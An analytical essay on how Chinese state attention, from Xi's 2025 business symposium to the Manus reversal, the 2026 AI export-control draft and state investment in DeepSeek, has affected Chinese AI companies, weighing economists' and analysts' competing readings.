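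Praise for Xi, like praise for DeepSeek, was safe to post, so it is weak evidence of what people believed. Liu Yonghao, one of the six speakers, could safely give his name when he told the People's Daily that Xi's remarks had inspired his company. Asking businesspeople on the record would not have shown how many shared the doubts of Yuan's sources. Pettis reaches a view of the economics similar to Xu's without relying on any judgement of Xi's character, which makes Xu's politics less of a worry.

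Lu Zhe, chief economist of the brokerage Soochow Securities, was optimistic in Caixin's *Why Xi's Meeting with Business Leaders is Good News for China's Economy* (2025). Donald Trump had just imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods, and private companies accounted for 64.9% of China's exports in 2024. Lu thought Xi's meeting would reassure these companies and steady expectations. He also noted that the authorities had begun to act against abusive law enforcement after a meeting of the Party's Politburo in September 2024, and had published a draft law to protect private business in October. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, reported that legislators would review the draft on 24 and 25 February.

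The change in policy had begun months before R1, which is a problem for Yuan's description of Xi's friendliness as "sudden" and weakens Xu's explanation of why Xi called the meeting. Larry Hu, an economist at the bank Macquarie whom Gordon quotes, thought Beijing was becoming more pro-business because a second trade war was approaching. DeepSeek may have affected the mood of the symposium more than the decision to hold it.

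Lu took comfort from a similar meeting that Xi held in 2018, during the first trade war, which helped calm the markets. *DeepSeek's Collision Course with Xi*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, cites the same meeting as a reason not to read too much into the new one. The precedent supports Yuan more than Lu, because Xi reassured entrepreneurs in 2018 when American pressure was rising, but two years later regulators stopped Ant's share sale.

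Investors were more hopeful than Yuan. By 18 February, the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had risen 28% since the start of the year, and Alibaba's shares had gained more than 55%. International Intrigue's *Is China's communist party getting business-friendly?* put the whole rally at $1.3 trillion.

Yet the rally began before Xi spoke. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* (2025) dates it from January and credits DeepSeek with changing the mood. According to Pettis, Shanghai shares rose strongly in the days before the symposium, largely because of DeepSeek, and only slightly on the day itself. They fell nearly 1% the next day, then recovered most of the loss. These movements suggest that investors had become more optimistic about Chinese AI, but they are much weaker evidence of whether investors trusted Xi. Shareholders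 can also profit from a company the state favours, even if its managers lose some independence.

The full text of Xi's speech, which Yuan could not have read in February, partly supports her doubts. His promises on unpaid bills and arbitrary fines address real complaints and are more specific than her column suggests. But he also asks for gratitude and wants companies to serve national goals, as she had described. China Brief's *Xi Seeks to Woo Foreign and Domestic Business* (2025) found no sign of a major change in policy and noted that the Party had been strengthening its cells inside private companies. It argued that most of the firms at the symposium were private only in name, because they depended on close ties to the state. If that is right, Xi was embracing favoured companies, and the meeting offered little to the many ordinary businesses that police and tax collectors were pressing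 for money.

Yuan had less evidence that official attention was already harming DeepSeek. Her account of Liang's busy political schedule comes from one unnamed investor, and at least one event is evidence against it. In the week before the symposium, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, held a technology meeting with Unitree, Alibaba's cloud business and other local firms, but DeepSeek was absent. Trivium China (2025), a policy research firm, thought DeepSeek had probably turned the invitation down. That is a guess, but it fits with Liang accepting invitations from Xi and the premier and otherwise keeping to himself.

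Before the symposium, Code Smith had raised the same worries as Yuan. Officials might take up researchers' time with study sessions, or demand "golden shares", which are small stakes with special voting rights. Government contracts might also make the company complacent. The article stresses that these risks are speculative, but it offers two precedents from the 1990s. The computer maker Lenovo won a large state tender in 1996, and direct sales to the state grew from 21% to 31% of its total. The scholar Douglas Fuller found that Lenovo then had less reason to innovate, since it could count on state support anyway.

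Huawei also received more help after its founder, Ren Zhengfei, met China's leader, Jiang Zemin, in 1994. But Ren was anxious to avoid running a sluggish state-owned enterprise, and he declined when officials offered more loans two years later. Huawei later spent 6 billion yuan developing a type of 3G mobile technology while the government kept delaying the networks that would use it. So state support does not always stifle a company, and a founder who can refuse some of it has a better chance of avoiding that. Yuan doubted that Liang would have much choice, writing that DeepSeek and other successful private companies "might not be able to avoid" official attention.

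## Has state attention helped or harmed Chinese AI companies?

By December 2026, Beijing had made it riskier for Chinese AI companies to move abroad or sell themselves to foreigners, and it was drafting limits on the technology they could export. Even so, Chinese companies had kept releasing open-weight models, and at least one came close to the leading American models.

Yuan was already worried about the state's effect on Chinese AI before Liang founded DeepSeek. In *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* (2023), a column she wrote five months earlier, she described technology entrepreneurs who had just realised how far China lagged behind. She blamed tighter censorship, greater state control and entrepreneurs' own reluctance to invest for the long term. Xu Chenggang, an economist she consulted again in February 2025, told her that any significant technology depends on the system in which people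 develop it. For example, he thought the government's limits on the industry might prevent Chinese companies from creating another app like Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China.

### How far does DeepSeek refute her?

Less than two years after that column, DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's o1. Chinese companies could still get near the front of the field, contrary to what a reader might have concluded from Yuan's argument.

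Yet DeepSeek had avoided most of the problems she listed. High-Flyer paid its bills, so Liang did not need investors who wanted quick returns. The company had no evident state backing and was little known until it succeeded. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call it a "small, unknown startup" and write that China's leaders seemed surprised by what their developers had achieved. Its success with apparently little official attention is therefore poor evidence that such attention is harmless.

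The state had also relaxed its demands. In April 2023, two months after Yuan's column, China's internet regulator proposed that developers of generative AI ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were softer. Liang founded DeepSeek that month. Yuan had described the pressure near its worst, and DeepSeek developed as it eased.

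Alibaba fits her argument less well. Regulators fined it $2.8 billion during the tech crackdown, yet it later built Qwen, a family of open-weight models with users around the world. However much the crackdown hurt Alibaba, the company could still do serious AI research.

Censorship also seems to have hurt AI developers less than Yuan feared. Singer and Sheehan suggest this is because only one user sees a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so officials can tolerate a few mistakes. Douyin is a mass medium, so DeepSeek's success does not settle whether Xu was right about apps like it.

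### Control after success

Singer and Sheehan, who work at the Carnegie Endowment, see the relaxation of 2023 as part of a cycle. When Chinese leaders think their country is behind in technology, they give companies more freedom and use technology to drive growth. When they feel strong, they tighten control. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
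|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US, or ahead, in some key areas | Growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021 | Tech crackdown, new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more help for industry |
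| From early 2025 | Competitive again, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Undecided |

On this account, a success like R1 should lead to more control. Singer and Sheehan didn't predict that outright, because in 2025 the two conditions behind the cycle diverged for the first time. Leaders were confident about AI, which gave them a reason to tighten controls, but the weak economy discouraged it. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year. Singer and Sheehan expected more controls if the economy improved.

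This is a sensible reading of the history, but it would be hard to disprove because it could explain a crackdown after DeepSeek by the leaders' confidence or leniency by the slump. It also rests on only three completed periods, which is few for establishing a pattern.

Singer and Sheehan saw early signs that the state was tightening control over DeepSeek. They cite reports that officials in Zhejiang were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, that the same officials had told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that some employees had given up their passports because they might know state secrets. The evidence of tightening from 2026 is firmer than these secondhand reports, but the best-documented case involves a different company.

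### Manus

Manus made an AI assistant that could do practical tasks for ordinary users. Its chief executive, Red Xiao, built it with a team in China, then moved the company to Singapore, dismissed the Chinese staff and closed its Chinese websites. Meta bought it in 2025 for $2 billion.

Potkin (2026) reports in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* that China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026. Xiao and another founder were reportedly barred from leaving the country. Browne (2026), in *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get*, called them "essentially hostages" while Meta's lawyers worked out how to separate the two companies. In Browne's view, officials expect start-ups to play for "Team China", and they thought Xiao had changed sides and taken Chinese technology along.

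Xi told entrepreneurs in February 2025 that "anything not forbidden is permitted", but the Manus case makes that promise look unreliable. Beijing ordered Meta to give up Manus weeks before publishing sweeping new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology in early June 2026. A founder selling a company in 2025 could not have consulted those rules. But China already had export laws, and Potkin reports that investigators were examining whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken them. The order may have had a legal basis that Xiao overlooked or hoped officials would not enforce.

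Yuan had feared that officials might smother companies they were trying to support, but they went after Manus for leaving. The case better supports the view of the founder who told her that the Party would always be wary of private business. It also affects companies that never planned to leave China. Start-up investors often get their money back when a larger company buys the start-up, and a Chinese founder now has to assume that Beijing may forbid or reverse a sale to an American buyer.

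### The export rules

In July 2026, three people familiar with the discussions told Potkin that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced AI. Two of them said the talks covered both open and closed models. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Nothing was settled, and any limits might apply only to future models.

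On 16 October, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a formal proposal to add 40 entries to China's catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibitions and 26 restrictions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover, among other things, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure.

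The restrictions matter more to commercial developers. They could cover any model with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, already exceed that size.

However, the draft has large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would not cover technology that companies have already made public, and they would simplify licensing for open-source exports. So Chinese companies could continue to sell access to their models from China. The draft would more strongly affect companies that let foreigners download and run their largest new models, the practice that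 made DeepSeek famous.

Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, but companies had to begin registering some technology transfers at once. Within a week, DeepSeek and a competitor, MiniMax, had state approval for global use of their models, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account's assurance that companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released.

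Some companies may prefer the new system. In *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), the Chinese news service Cailianshe quotes the founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad. The founder says that before the draft, small companies had to guess where the legal limits were, and many held back from foreign business to be safe. A clear procedure could help them. But the article quotes nobody who thinks the rules are a burden, and an obscure company may need much longer to register than a famous one that finished in days.

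The export rules are also weak evidence of how Xi feels about private business, because Washington did something similar. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington has since lifted the controls on Fable. Both governments now treat the strongest AI as a security matter, so a private company in either country can lose foreign customers.

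### Is Beijing closing its open models?

Two weeks before the draft came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke took the opposite view after the draft's release, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). Thorbecke thinks Beijing is letting the models go abroad for now while making clear that it could stop them.

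In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) makes the fullest case that Beijing has good reasons to keep Chinese AI models open. Open releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut the high prices American developers charge, which must appeal to officials who resent American chip controls.

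Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict downloads of Chinese AI models. Chinese internet users have to verify their identities several times to reach a large audience, developers build some political controls into the models, and the hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Hacking is a more plausible reason for restrictions. A US and UK government analysis rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind, but if those abilities improve, Beijing may become less willing to let anyone in the world download the models.

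In July 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment. Webster notes that the speech's next item was keeping AI secure and controllable. He concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The October draft fits his view best, since it exempts models that are already public and leaves officials free to be strict or lenient with future ones.

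### DeepSeek's founder and its new shareholders

In the February column, Yuan raised a more specific worry, that political duties would take up Liang's time. Browne wrote in May 2026 that Liang had "dropped out of sight" shortly after his televised meeting with Xi, and that people were gossiping about why. Browne added that there was no evidence Liang was in trouble.

By July Liang had been meeting privately with investors, and his remarks from those meetings had leaked, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026). In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, Feng (2026) read the transcript as showing a founder who pursues an ultimate goal in AI over short-term gains. If the transcript is genuine, Liang still had the patience that Yuan had found lacking among Chinese entrepreneurs in 2023. His absence from public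 view suggests, if anything, that political duties were not taking up his time, since founders who spend their time pleasing officials usually appear in photographs with them, though he could be meeting them privately.

The state has also bought into DeepSeek. The company took outside money for the first time in 2026. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) puts the first round at about 50 billion yuan, with China's national AI fund among the investors. A second round in the autumn raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Registration records examined in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list China Mobile and China Telecom, two of the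 state telecom operators that had announced partnerships with DeepSeek in early 2025.

This investment helps DeepSeek, which needs money to train larger models. State investors are hard for any Chinese AI company to avoid because, according to Browne, the state operates almost all of the country's top venture capital funds. But shareholders can ask for things that customers cannot, so a company with state shareholders will find it harder to keep its distance from the government.

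Liang's wealth and his stake in DeepSeek give him some protection. He supplied about 20 billion yuan of the first round himself, more than anyone else. In July, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026) put his fortune at $36 billion and noted that he had kept much more of his company than his American counterparts had of theirs. When his remarks leaked, he was able to tell investors to wait, which few Chinese founders could do, and they came back with more money than he had first asked for.

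### Have the models suffered?

There is little sign that Chinese models have fallen further behind, as they should have if state attention had badly damaged Chinese AI. In July 2026 Potkin reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. In October AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies were finding ways around American chip controls to narrow the gap.

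The comparison with leading American models may make GLM-5.2 look better than it is, because only some trusted US organisations could use Mythos at the time. Liang's leaked estimate of a gap of six to 18 months was also less optimistic.

State support for DeepSeek did not stifle competition either, though Yuan had feared it might. DeepSeek kept releasing open-weight models, including V4 in 2026, and so did Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Official enthusiasm for DeepSeek did not make it a monopoly, though it may have drawn customers and funding away from other companies.

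DeepSeek's fame helped some other Chinese AI companies. Webster argues that Chinese start-ups learned from it how much attention, investment and talent they could attract by giving a model away. Singer and Sheehan describe local governments and state-owned companies rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models, partly to impress Beijing. Because the models were open, provinces could build their own applications on them without paying to train a model from scratch. That may waste public money where nobody needs the application, but it creates work for many companies besides DeepSeek.

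### Two governments at once

It is hard to say how much Beijing is responsible for this record, because American chip controls have affected the same companies throughout. AsiaOne, reporting on the October draft, credits the controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that DeepSeek might be late with its next reasoning model because it lacked high-end chips. If a Chinese laboratory is behind, the reason could be a shortage of chips, interference from officials, or very good competitors.

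The same difficulty affects the other evidence. Singer and Sheehan attribute investors' caution in early 2025 to slow growth, regulation and geopolitical uncertainty. The United States had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. Chinese companies release open models partly because of American policy, too. Webster notes that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware.

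Strong results cannot settle the question either, because nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done if the state had left them alone. They might be ahead of the Americans by now, or they might be further behind for lack of state customers and capital.

Rankings of models also leave out the companies that founders decided not to start in China. Browne predicted in May that after Xiao's ordeal some founders would head "for the exits". Counting how many leave would test Yuan's worry more directly than any benchmark. But exit bans and investigations also deter people from leaving, so a low count could mean that founders are content or afraid to go.
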